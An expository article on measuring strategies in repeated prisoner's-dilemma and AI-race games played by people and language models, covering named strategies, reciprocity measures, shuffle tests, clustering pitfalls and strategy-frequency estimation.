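# Human and language-model players in repeated prisoner's-dilemma-style games: behavioural types and overall cooperation rates

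## The games, and the question of rate or type

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. A player always scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Researchers have used the game for decades to study cooperation, often in a repeated form, where the same two players play many rounds and can react to earlier ones. In the last few years, they have also had large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the game. Researchers commonly summarize how a player behaves by the overall rate, which is the share of the player's choices that are cooperative.

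Suppose Ada and Ben each play ten rounds with different partners. Ada cooperates for the first six rounds. Her partner defects only in round six, but Ada defects in all four remaining rounds. Ben cooperates in the first round and then copies his partner's previous move. His partner defects in four of the first nine rounds, so Ben also defects four times. Both players have an overall cooperation rate of 0.6, but in an eleventh round, if both partners had just cooperated, Ben would cooperate and Ada would defect.

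Only the trajectory, the full ordered record of a player's and the partner's moves, shows the difference between Ada and Ben. Each follows a different strategy, a rule for choosing the next move given the history so far. The question is whether the play of people and language models also has structure that the overall cooperation rate doesn't capture, and whether the players fall into distinct types, groups that follow similar strategies. There might be no distinct types because strategies vary continuously from player to player. Or each player might cooperate at random with some personal probability, in which case the player's cooperation rate would fully describe their play.

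This matters to people who use such games to study models because a model's cooperation rate depends partly on its partner. Suppose one model always cooperates and another copies its partner as Ben does. With a partner who always cooperates, both have a cooperation rate of 1.0. With a partner who always defects, over ten rounds, the first model's rate is still 1.0 and the second's is 0.1. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, say they study models through games because models increasingly interact with people and other AI agents. In that setting, the partner will often be new. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, also question what a reported rate measures. It might be a stable property of the model, an artefact of the payoffs and wording, or the result of a particular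 rule.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Game theorists write the four payoffs as letters. T (temptation) goes to a player who defects against a cooperator, R (reward) to each of two cooperators, P (punishment) to each of two defectors, and S (the sucker's payoff) to a cooperator whose partner defects. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The usual numbers are 5, 3, 1 and 0:

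| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 each | player 0, partner 5 |
| **Player defects** | player 5, partner 0 | 1 each |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. So in a single round defection is the better reply to either move, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. With these payoffs 2R is larger than T + S (6 against 5), so two players cannot earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round.

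Repetition changes the incentives because defecting now can lower a player's later payoffs. If the game ends after each round with probability w, it lasts 1/w rounds on average. Against a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then always defects, a player who always cooperates expects 3/w points. A player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + (1/w − 1), or 4 + 1/w. Cooperating does at least as well when w is one half or less. At w = 0.2, for example, cooperating earns 15 points on average and defecting earns 9. The usual name for this incentive to cooperate is the shadow of the future, and it shrinks as w grows.

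The calculation does not make cooperation the only right answer. Against a partner who always defects, the best reply is still to defect. Theory allows many strategies in the repeated game, so researchers have to observe how people and models play it.

The argument fails if the players know which round is last. If both know that the game has exactly ten rounds, each should defect in round ten because nothing follows it. Each can foresee that defection, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to the first round. This reasoning is called backward induction, and experimenters often hide the end of the game to avoid it. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, ran ten-round games both ways, telling the models in one treatment that the game would last at least ten rounds and in the other that it would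 last exactly ten. Not mentioning the length differs slightly from announcing a stopping probability, since the player has to guess how long the game is likely to continue.

### The named strategies

A few strategies come up so often that they have names. The table gives each one's rule and the moves it produces (C for cooperate, D for defect) against the same partner, who plays C D C C D D C C.

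| Strategy | Rule | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | Cooperate in every round | C C C C C C C C |
| Always Defect | Defect in every round | D D D D D D D D |
| Tit-for-Tat | Cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move | C C D C C D D C |
| Grim | Cooperate until the first defection, then defect for ever | C C D D D D D D |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | Cooperate first; repeat the last move if the partner cooperated, switch if the partner defected | C C D D D C D D |

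In the opening example, Ada played Grim and Ben played Tit-for-Tat. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is the least intuitive of the five strategies. A player using it repeats a move after a win (5 or 3 points) and switches after a loss (1 or 0). The player therefore keeps exploiting a partner who continues to cooperate, and tries cooperation again after both defect.

All five are memory-one strategies, meaning that each move depends only on what both players did in the previous round. This includes Grim, which defects in every round after the other player's first defection. Once a Grim player starts to defect, no later round can be one of mutual cooperation, so the rule "cooperate after mutual cooperation, otherwise defect" produces the same moves.

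Pal and colleagues write a memory-one strategy as five probabilities of cooperating: in the first round, after mutual cooperation, after being exploited, after exploiting the partner, and after mutual defection. Tit-for-Tat is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is (1, 1, 0, 0, 1), so they differ only in the last two situations. The notation can also describe players who fall between the textbook rules. For example, a player who copies the partner but forgives one defection in three has 1/3 in place of each zero in Tit-for-Tat, a variant called generous Tit-for-Tat.

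### The race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, built a repeated game around a different story. Two participants, paired online, each act as a company racing the other to develop a technology. In every round both choose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moves a company forward 1 step, Unsafe 1.5 steps. The round also pays points:

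| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Company plays Safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Company plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

These numbers come from dividing 4 points between the two companies in proportion to their speed that round, then subtracting 1 point from any company that plays Safe. Two Safe companies therefore get 4/2 − 1 = 1 point each, while an Unsafe company facing a Safe one gets 1.5/2.5 of the 4 points, or 2.4.

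The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it ends with probability 0.2, so it lasts nine rounds on average. (The instructions gave the average as ten, an arithmetical error that Fernández Domingos and Han noticed only when they analysed the data.) The company with more steps at the end wins a 100-point prize, and tied companies split it equally.

A company that plays Unsafe risks a setback at the end of the race. The probability is the share of its choices that were Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, which is the same for both companies and fixed for the whole race. Only a winner or tied winner faces this risk. If the setback happens, that company loses everything it earned in the race, including its round payoffs and the prize. A company that finishes behind keeps its round payoffs, however often it played Unsafe. Between rounds,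 participants see both companies' last moves and the payoffs, risk and progress so far. The overall rate in this game is the share of choices that are Unsafe.

Here is a short race with a maximum risk of 0.6 that happens to stop after round five:

| Round | A's move | B's move | Points, A / B | Total steps, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1 / 1 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 / 0.6 | 2.5 / 2 |
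| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.0 / 2.0 | 4 / 3.5 |
| 4 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 / 2.4 | 5 / 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 / 0.6 | 6.5 / 6 |

Company A has 8.4 points from the rounds and wins the 100-point prize, for a total of 108.4. It played Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so its setback risk is 0.6 × 3/5 = 0.36 and its expected payoff is 0.64 × 108.4, about 69.4. Company B keeps its 6.6 points. If B had played Unsafe in round five as well, it would have made up the half-step between them and the race would have ended level at 6.5 steps. Each company would then have had 8 points from the rounds, half the prize and a setback risk of 0.36, so B's expected payoff would have been 0.64 × 58, about 37.1.

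Company B was playing Tit-for-Tat, with Safe counting as cooperation. Fernández Domingos and Han call this strategy Conditionally Safe. They also consider Always Safe, Always Unsafe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which opens with Unsafe and then copies the rival. A player in the race can also respond to being ahead or behind, but none of these four strategies does so directly.

The resemblance to the prisoner's dilemma is that Unsafe, like defection, pays more in every round whatever the other player does. But the order of the round payoffs is T > P > R > S, a game that theorists call Deadlock. Two companies that both play Unsafe earn 2 points each, twice what two Safe companies earn, so within a round mutual Unsafe play does no harm to the players. The harm can come only through the setback. Over an average race of nine rounds, the expected totals for a company that never changes its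 move are:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

Two Safe companies earn 50 + 9 = 59 each, and two Unsafe companies earn 68 × (1 − maximum risk) each, so mutual Safe play is better only when the maximum risk exceeds about 0.132. At 0.1, both players do slightly better by being Unsafe, so "the cooperative choice" is a questionable label for Safe. At 0.6 and 0.9, mutual Safe play is far better than mutual Unsafe play, but a company that always plays Unsafe against a Safe rival earns less than it would by playing Safe. The totals follow the order of a true prisoner's dilemma only for maximum risks between about 0.132 and 0.515, a range that includes none of the three treatments.

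Companies still have a subtler incentive to play Unsafe. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a company can play Unsafe once and Safe thereafter, finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 0.6, this strategy carries a setback risk of under 7 per cent and has an expected payoff of about 103 points, compared with 59 for always playing Safe.

### How a language model takes a seat

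A language model works in text, so an experimenter has to put the game into words and turn the model's reply back into a move. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) describes a software framework that does this. A configuration file sets the payoffs, the number of rounds, whether the players know that number, the model, the language and any personality. In each round, the software fills a template with the rules and the history so far, which serves as the player's memory, and sends this prompt to the model. It then reads a move from the reply, works out the payoffs and adds the round to the history.

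Prompts differ a good deal. Pal and colleagues avoid the vocabulary of the game. Their prompt labels the options L and R, lists the points for each combination and the outcome of the previous round, and ends by asking for a single character. In their main experiment, each model answers 50 times for the first round and 50 times for each of the four possible previous outcomes, rather than playing full games. These answers give the five cooperation probabilities directly. Because the prompt shows only one past round, the resulting strategy is necessarily memory-one.

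Han and colleagues use FAIRGAME's version, a criminal interrogation in which the model has to minimize penalties of 0, 2, 6 or 10. It is the same dilemma with the signs reversed. Their prompt includes the full history of play, the number of rounds (ten) and a one-line persona such as "You are selfish."

Studies also need rules for turning a model's reply into a move. *Skill Issue* (2026), which lets players exchange messages before each choice, requires the decision to contain the word Cooperate or Defect in square brackets. Han and colleagues accept free text, ask again up to twice if the software cannot find a move, and then record a defection. That defection enters the history, where the other player can react to it. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) have models play the race game and mark a whole race as contaminated after one such failure. They also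 collect both replies before revealing either, and have the software do all the scoring.

Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different moves. Experimenters therefore run each game many times and treat one model's games as a population to compare with a sample of people. The two differ somewhat because a human sample consists of many individuals who typically play once, while a single system plays all the games in a model's population.

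The opponent also varies between experiments. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) pits a model against five fixed strategies without telling it which one it faces, while Akata and colleagues use other models, simple human-like strategies and people. Many experiments rely on self-play, in which copies of the same model play both sides. Self-play is convenient, but a model that never defects first will never face a defection, so its games can't show how it would respond to one.

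## What an overall rate leaves out, and what a short game can show

Suppose a player cooperates with the same probability p in every round, regardless of what either player did before. A ten-round sequence with k cooperative moves then has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k). This probability depends on the number of cooperative moves but not their order, so the full record gives no more information about this player than the count does. Play has structure beyond the overall rate only if the probability of cooperating varies with the round or with earlier moves.

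It fails if the player responds to the partner. It also fails if the player's moves depend on the player's own past or on the round number: some players repeat themselves, some drift towards defection, and some defect when they know the end is near. Here are three players who face the same partner:

| | Moves in rounds 1 to 10 | Cooperates after partner's C | Cooperates after partner's D | Repeats own last move |
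|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner** | C C D D C C D D C C | | | |
| **Player 1** | D C C D D C C D D C | 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 9 |
| **Player 2** | C D C D C D C D C D | 2 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 9 |
| **Player 3** | C C C C C D D D D D | 2 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 8 of 9 |

All three players have an overall cooperation rate of 0.5. Player 1 defects first and then copies the partner, so its cooperation rate is 1.0 higher after the partner plays C than after the partner plays D. For players 2 and 3 the same difference is −0.1, and nothing suggests that either responds to the partner's moves. They differ in that player 2 never repeats its own last move and player 3 almost always does.

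Whether players form distinct groups is a separate question, because it is about a population. If everyone copies their partner in some rounds and tosses a coin in the rest, and the share of copying is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across players, then almost everyone responds to their partner, but there are no types. If instead half of the players cooperate at random 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time, there are two clear groups, and each player's overall cooperation rate is enough to identify them. Researchers can therefore find reciprocity where there are no types, or find groups that don't differ in how they react to a partner.

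### Reciprocity, persistence and matching

A player's reaction to the last round comes down to four probabilities of cooperating: p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD. The player's own last move comes first, so p_CD is the probability of cooperating after the player cooperated and the partner defected. Han and colleagues turn the four probabilities into an average and three contrasts:

- reciprocity = (p_CC + p_DC)/2 − (p_CD + p_DD)/2
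- persistence = (p_CC + p_CD)/2 − (p_DC + p_DD)/2
- matching = (p_CC + p_DD)/2 − (p_CD + p_DC)/2

Reciprocity compares rounds after the partner cooperated with rounds after the partner defected. Persistence makes the same comparison for the player's own last move. Matching is high for a player who cooperates after both made the same move and defects after they made different ones, which is what Win-Stay-Lose-Shift prescribes. No information is lost, since the average and the contrasts together give back the four probabilities. (For example, p_CC is the average plus half the sum of the three contrasts.)

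| | p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching | p_CD − p_DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always Defect | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-Tat, player 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
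| Player 3 | 2/3, 1, 0, 0 | −1/6 | 5/6 | −1/6 | 1 |

A strategy with no persistence and no matching depends only on the partner's last move, and theorists call it reactive. Tit-for-Tat is reactive. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) gives two examples of deterministic memory-one strategies that are not reactive, Grim and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift.

Player 2's reciprocity is exactly 0 here, although the simpler comparison gave −0.1. Player 2 always alternates, and its own previous move was C in three of the five rounds that followed a partner's C, but in only two of the four that followed a partner's D. This imbalance affects the simpler comparison, but the contrast removes it by giving equal weight to rounds after the player's own C and own D.

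The difference p_CD − p_DC, in the last column of the table, equals persistence minus reciprocity, because p_CC and p_DD cancel in the subtraction. It therefore can't separate the two. Players 1 and 2 both have a value of −1, the first because of perfect copying and the second because of perfect alternation. The difference can look like a measure of reciprocity because it compares the two situations in which the players did different things, and a copier defects in one and cooperates in the other. Read that way, a player with persistence of 0.5 and reciprocity of 0.2 would seem to punish cooperation, because its value is +0.3, the opposite sign from Tit-for-Tat. Han and colleagues warn that the literature often makes this mistake.

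None of this covers rules with a longer memory, or a company in the race game that reacts to its lead rather than to the last round.

### How little fits into five or ten moves

In the shortest races each company makes only five moves, and with two options per move there are 32 possible sequences. Grouped by the number of cooperative (or Unsafe) moves, from zero to five, there are 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1 sequences. A player with a rate of 0 or 1 can have played only one sequence, while a player who departed from their usual move once can have played any of five, which differ only in when the departure came.

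Information theory can be used to measure how much an overall rate leaves out. If every move is a fair coin toss, a five-round game contains five bits of information, of which the number of cooperative moves accounts for about 2.2 and their order for the other 2.8. If the player instead cooperates with 90 per cent probability on each move, the order accounts for only about 1.0 bit. Order carries more information in longer games. Over ten fair tosses, it accounts for about 7.3 of the 10 bits, and the count for 2.7.

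In 39.5 per cent of the 24,000 records of ten-round prisoner's dilemmas from Han and colleagues, the player cooperated in every round or in none. The share ranged from 8.6 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 60.4 per cent for Qwen3 235B. Such a record can still help identify the player's rule if the partner's moves varied. A player who cooperates ten times with a partner who keeps defecting is not playing Tit-for-Tat. If the partner also made the same move every round, many rules fit the record.

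Players also make slips or choose partly at random, so even an informative round gives only limited evidence of which rule they follow. Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift prescribe different moves only after the player's own defection. Suppose the two rules are equally likely at the start and a player departs from the rule in one round in ten. A single round after a defection then moves the odds to 9 to 1 at most, and two such rounds that agree move them to 81 to 1. With slips in one round in five, the figures are 4 to 1 and 16 to 1. A player who cooperates in nine rounds of ten provides one such round, or none if the defection comes last. In *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Kim, Choi and Baek (2021) build this difficulty into their theory, in which players can't see each other's strategies and have to infer them by Bayes' rule from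 a limited number of observed moves.

Players in a short game may also not have settled on a rule. Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments*, had people play for 100 rounds and concluded that experiments with fewer than 25 rounds mostly capture people learning the game. Player 3 may have switched after round five because they changed their mind while learning.

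### The partner's part in the record

Against a partner who always cooperates, Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat, Grim and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift all cooperate in every round. Researchers call such rules observationally equivalent because no analysis of those games can tell them apart. When Pal and colleagues asked models for a move after each possible outcome of the previous round, GPT-4o cooperated only after mutual cooperation (Grim), and Claude Sonnet 4 defected only after being exploited, a strategy called Forgiver. But in full games of unannounced length, the five models in the study cooperated in all ten rounds against one another and against themselves. Their overall cooperation rates were all 1.0, as were their rates after mutual cooperation, the only history that occurred.

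A partner who defects at the right moments makes the rules visible. Suppose that the partner plays C D C D D in the first five rounds of a six-round game, whatever the player does:

| Strategy | Moves against a constant cooperator | Moves against C D C D D | Rate in the second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | C C C C C C | C C C C C C | 1.00 |
| Forgiver | C C C C C C | C C D C D C | 0.67 |
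| Tit-for-Tat | C C C C C C | C C D C D D | 0.50 |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | C C C C C C | C C D D C D | 0.50 |
| Grim | C C C C C C | C C D D D D | 0.33 |
| Always Defect | D D D D D D | D D D D D D | 0.00 |

Six rounds are enough to separate all six rules, provided that nobody slips. The rate still can't separate Tit-for-Tat from Win-Stay-Lose-Shift.

When the partner is another player, the histories that come up depend on both of them. Two memory-one strategies form a Markov chain, a process that moves from one of the four outcomes (CC, CD, DC, DD) to the next with fixed probabilities, so the two strategies together determine the cooperation rates. If a reactive player cooperates with probability a after its partner cooperates and b after its partner defects, its long-run cooperation rate x against a copy of itself satisfies x = ax + b(1 − x), which gives x = b/(1 − a + b). With a = 0.9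 and b = 0.1, the rate is 0.5. Raising both probabilities by 0.05 raises the rate to 0.75. Against a partner who tosses coins, the same two strategies would have rates of 0.50 and 0.55. Self-play can turn a small difference between two models' rules into a large difference between their rates.

A partner who reacts can also make a player look reciprocal. Suppose player 3 makes the same moves as before, five Cs and then five Ds, but against a partner who plays Tit-for-Tat. The partner's moves are C C C C C C D D D D. Player 3 cooperates in four of the six rounds that follow a partner's C and in none of the three that follow a D. The difference in cooperation rates is 0.67, compared with −0.1 against the first partner. The apparent response comes entirely from the partner's copying. Looking at the four histories separately would fix this, but one of them (the player cooperates, the partner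 defects) never occurs in this game.

Missing histories are common even with much more data. Heller and Tubul (2023), in *Strategies in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, analysed 145,802 choices by 1,734 people, most of whom played many games. Only 68 per cent of these people had met all four histories. Where a history was missing, Heller and Tubul filled in the person's overall cooperation rate. This is reasonable, but it makes people look less responsive than they may be. For example, someone who mostly defects, and so never reaches mutual cooperation, gets a low p_CC even though they might have cooperated after it.

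Experimenters can avoid much of this by scripting the partner. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes games in which every model faces the same 13 fixed strategies, including Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat, Grim, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, a coin-tosser and a player who does the opposite of the model's last move. Only Always Cooperate, Always Defect and the coin-tosser ignore what the model does. The other ten respond to it, so two models that face Tit-for-Tat, for example, will soon have different histories, and their rates differ partly for that reason. To compare how models react, experimenters should either script the moves themselves, as in the table above, or compare probabilities after the same history. Pal and colleagues control the history most fully by asking about every history directly, but the model then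 responds to a description of the last round instead of playing a game.

### Shuffling a player's moves

A simple test can check whether there is any pattern in the order of a player's moves. It compares some measure of order in the player's record with the same measure in every rearrangement of those moves. If the player chose at random with a fixed probability, all rearrangements were equally likely, so the value for the real record should be typical. Every rearrangement has the same cooperation rate, so the rate cannot account for any pattern the test detects.

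Five Cs and five Ds can be arranged in 252 ways. Only two of these contain no repeats, like player 2's record, and only two contain eight, like player 3's, so each pattern has a 0.8 per cent chance of arising if the order is random. Player 1's record is the only arrangement that copies the partner perfectly after round one. A flawless pattern is therefore detectable in ten rounds but not in five, where any given mix of Cs and Ds has at most ten arrangements and no single record can have a probability below 1 in 10. The same limit applies to a player who defects once in ten rounds. Short games can yield this kind of evidence only when researchers combine many of them.

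Shuffling also avoids an error that misled researchers in another field for three decades. In 1985 Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky tested whether basketball players have a "hot hand", which would make them more likely to score after a run of hits. They compared each player's success rate after hits with the rate after misses, found almost no difference, and concluded that the hot hand was an illusion. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* that this comparison is biased. For a person who chooses at random in a sequence of length n, the success rate after a success minus the rate after a failure has an expected value of −1/(n − 1) rather than zero.

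The reason is easiest to see with a player who cooperates in five of ten rounds. After a C, only four Cs remain among the other nine moves, so the next move is C with a probability of roughly 4/9. After a D, five Cs remain among the other nine, so the probability is roughly 5/9. The expected difference is −1/9 at any cooperation rate between 0 and 1 in a ten-round game, and −1/4 in a five-round game. Measuring persistence player by player in short games and comparing the average with zero therefore underestimates it. Correcting for this bias raised the basketball players' average advantage after three hits from 3 percentage points to 13. The shuffle needs no correction because the rearranged sequences contain the same bias as the real one.

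Pooling all the players removes most of that bias but introduces a larger one with the opposite sign. Han and colleagues told half of each model's players that they were cooperative and half that they were selfish. Qwen cooperated in 7.2 per cent of rounds when told it was cooperative and, oddly, in 79.8 per cent when told it was selfish. If two equal groups of players chose at random at those rates, a move after a C in the pooled data would usually come from the group that cooperates more, and a move after a D from the other. Players would appear to cooperate 74 per cent of the time after their own C and 20 per cent after their own D. Persistence would appear to be 0.54, even though no player had any. Shuffling moves only within each player's record corrects this bias too.

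The meaning of a significant result depends on how many players contribute to it. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, show that permutation tests, which shuffle the data, are the only tests that keep the false-positive rate exactly where the researcher sets it. When they applied these tests to the same basketball data and allowed for the number of players tested, the evidence against randomness came from one shooter of 26, who had hit 16 shots in a row just after missing 15 out of 18. Miller and Sanjurjo see a more widespread effect, with five players individually significant. Both teams agree that the average player's record differs from what coin-tossing would produce, but one extreme player can be enough to cause that difference. Ritzwoller and Romano also calculate that 100 shots per person were too few to detect streakiness of a realistic size, and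 a ten-round game has only a tenth as many moves.

Shuffling cannot identify the cause of a pattern. Miller and Sanjurjo distinguish players whose success makes the next success more likely from players who are in a good spell. The equivalent distinction in a repeated game is between a player who repeats moves out of habit and one who changed plan halfway through. Both have long runs, and both would fail the test for randomness. Shuffling also cannot establish reciprocity when the partner reacts, because it removes both the player's response to the partner and the partner's response to the player.

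### Why a clustering algorithm always finds clusters

To look for types, researchers often describe each player by a few numbers, such as the cooperation rates in the first round and after each of the four histories, and treat these numbers as a point in space. They most often group the points with k-means. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm picks k starting centres. It then assigns each player to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its players, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Heller and Tubul ran it from 300 different sets of starting centres and kept the result with the smallest total squared distance between players and their centres.

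The clustering procedure divides the players into however many clusters it is set to find, so it cannot show that there are no groups. The usual guide to the number of clusters, k, is the elbow rule, which picks the point where a plot of total squared distance against k flattens. But the curve also flattens when there are no groups. If players are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, the share of the squared distance remaining is 1/k², so two clusters remove 75 per cent, three remove 89 per cent, four 94 per cent and five 96 per cent. The plot then has a plausible elbow at two or three, even though the players form a continuum.

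Another guide is the silhouette score, which compares each player's average distance to the members of their own cluster with the distance to the nearest other cluster. It is 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. Montero-Porras and colleagues report scores of 0.54 for people who kept the same partner and 0.42 for people whose partner changed every round. Scores in this range don't rule out a continuum. The evenly spread line, cut in half, scores about 0.63, although the numbers aren't directly comparable because the study's data have more dimensions than a line. The clusters also group people by how often each joint outcome occurred, so two partners who cooperate throughout will land in the same cluster even if one plays Grim and the other Always Cooperate.

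Chance can produce types as well. Suppose that a hundred identical players toss fair coins for ten rounds. About a third of them will have a rate below 0.4 or above 0.6, and k-means will divide the players into a cooperative group and an uncooperative one. The four conditional probabilities are noisier still, because each is estimated from about two moves. With exactly two moves after each history, a coin-tosser has a 1 in 2 chance of making the same move both times after a given history, and so a 1 in 16 chance of doing this after all four and appearing to follow a memory-one rule perfectly.

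Clusters may still reflect real groups of players. Heller and Tubul found that when they raised k, the number of clusters, the algorithm usually added a new cluster and left the old ones roughly where they were. In an evenly spread population, every centre would have to move to make room for the new one, so this stability is some evidence that players do bunch together. A stronger test would be to simulate players from a continuum with the same average, spread and number of rounds, run the same algorithm on them, and see whether the real players form tighter clusters than the simulated ones.

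### Prediction against a rate-only baseline

A typology that describes something real should help to predict moves that were not used to build it. Its predictions should be compared with those of a rate-only baseline, which uses each player's own past cooperation rate as the prediction for every round. A coin toss is too weak a baseline, because if a player cooperates in 19 rounds out of 20, guessing "cooperate" every time is right 95 per cent of the time, and a typology that achieves 95 per cent has added nothing.

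The choice of baseline affects how impressive a result looks. Heller and Tubul score their five clusters on a scale they call completeness, where zero is a model that gives every choice a probability of one half and 100 per cent is a model that uses each person's actual frequencies after every history. The five clusters score 85.3 per cent, which is high for so few groups, but the score doesn't measure how much they improve on a model that knows only each person's overall cooperation rate. That model would already score far above zero, because some people defect nearly all the time and it would predict them very well. The model at the top of the scale also has an advantage, because its frequencies come from the same choices it has to predict.

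It also matters which games researchers set aside for the test. If the new games involve the same kind of partner, a player's old rate will usually carry over, and knowing the rule adds little. The rule should be most useful with a new kind of partner. A Tit-for-Tat player who has met only cooperators has a past rate of 1.0. Against a constant defector, a prediction from that rate alone would be wrong in nine rounds out of ten, while a prediction from the rule would be right in all of them. But researchers can't infer the rule from games in which every move was C, so the earlier games have to include some defections by the partner.

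## What experiments with people show about strategy types

In most laboratory experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, economists pair students anonymously over computers, give the two moves neutral names, pay students according to the points they earn, and use a random draw after each round to decide whether the game continues. When a game ends, everyone starts again with a new partner. The people in Heller and Tubul's data made 84 choices each on average, so we can learn much more about their strategies than we could from one game of five or ten rounds.

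### Estimating shares from a list of strategies

Economists usually infer strategies from such records with the strategy frequency estimation method, which Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, introduced in 2011. It has four steps:

1. The researcher draws up a list of strategies, such as Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat and Grim.
2. For every person and every strategy on the list, the researcher works out what the strategy prescribes in each round, given what both players have actually done so far, and counts the person's departures from it.
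3. The researcher assumes that each person follows one strategy throughout but makes the wrong move with the same probability e in every round. Someone who departs from a strategy m times in n moves would then produce that record with probability (1 − e)^(n − m) × e^m.
4. Nobody knows which strategy a given person follows, so the researcher averages these probabilities, weighting each strategy by its share of the population, and multiplies together the averages for all the people. A computer searches for the shares and the error rate that make this product as large as possible (the maximum likelihood).

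Suppose someone plays C C D C C C D C against a partner who plays C D C C D D C C, and that e is 0.1:

| Strategy | Prescribed moves | Departures | Probability of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | C C D C C D D C | 1 | 0.048 |
| Always Cooperate | C C C C C C C C | 2 | 0.0053 |
| Grim | C C D D D D D D | 4 | 0.00007 |
| Always Defect | D D D D D D D D | 6 | 0.0000008 |

If the four strategies had equal shares, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that this person was a Tit-for-Tat player and about a 10 per cent chance that they were an unconditional cooperator. But the shares come from everyone's records together. If the rest of the sample contained hardly any unconditional cooperators, this person would count almost entirely towards Tit-for-Tat.

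The result depends heavily on which strategies are on the list. The shares always add up to 100 per cent, so someone whose rule is missing is still counted towards the listed strategies, and pushes up the error rate. The method also assumes a constant error rate, so someone who deliberately tosses a coin after one particular outcome, but is otherwise consistent, will look like a careless follower of Grim or Tit-for-Tat.

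### A few strategies, in a game that rewards them or doesn't

Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment varied the chance of another round and the reward for mutual cooperation. These are the overall cooperation rates, as Heller and Tubul tabulate them, with a measure of risk called SizeBad in brackets:

| Chance of another round | Low reward | Medium reward | High reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10% (100%) | 18% (72%) | 35% (38%) |
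| 3/4 | 20% (81%) | 59% (27%) | 76% (16%) |

With a low reward and a 1/2 chance of another round, no equilibrium includes cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation in such games fell to low levels as people gained experience. With a low reward and a 3/4 chance, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but people still cooperated only 20 per cent of the time, so a cooperative equilibrium does not guarantee that people will cooperate.

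SizeBad comes closer. It measures how confident a player has to be in the partner before cooperation is worth trying. Suppose your partner plays either Grim or Always Defect, and you have to choose between the same two strategies. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 0.8 chance of another round, Grim earns an average of 15 points against Grim and 4 against Always Defect, while Always Defect earns 9 against Grim and 5 against Always Defect. Grim is therefore the better choice if the probability that your partner plays Grim is above 1/7, so SizeBad is 1/7, or about 14 per cent. It rises to 50 per cent if the chance of another round drops to 0.6, and to 100 per cent at 0.5.

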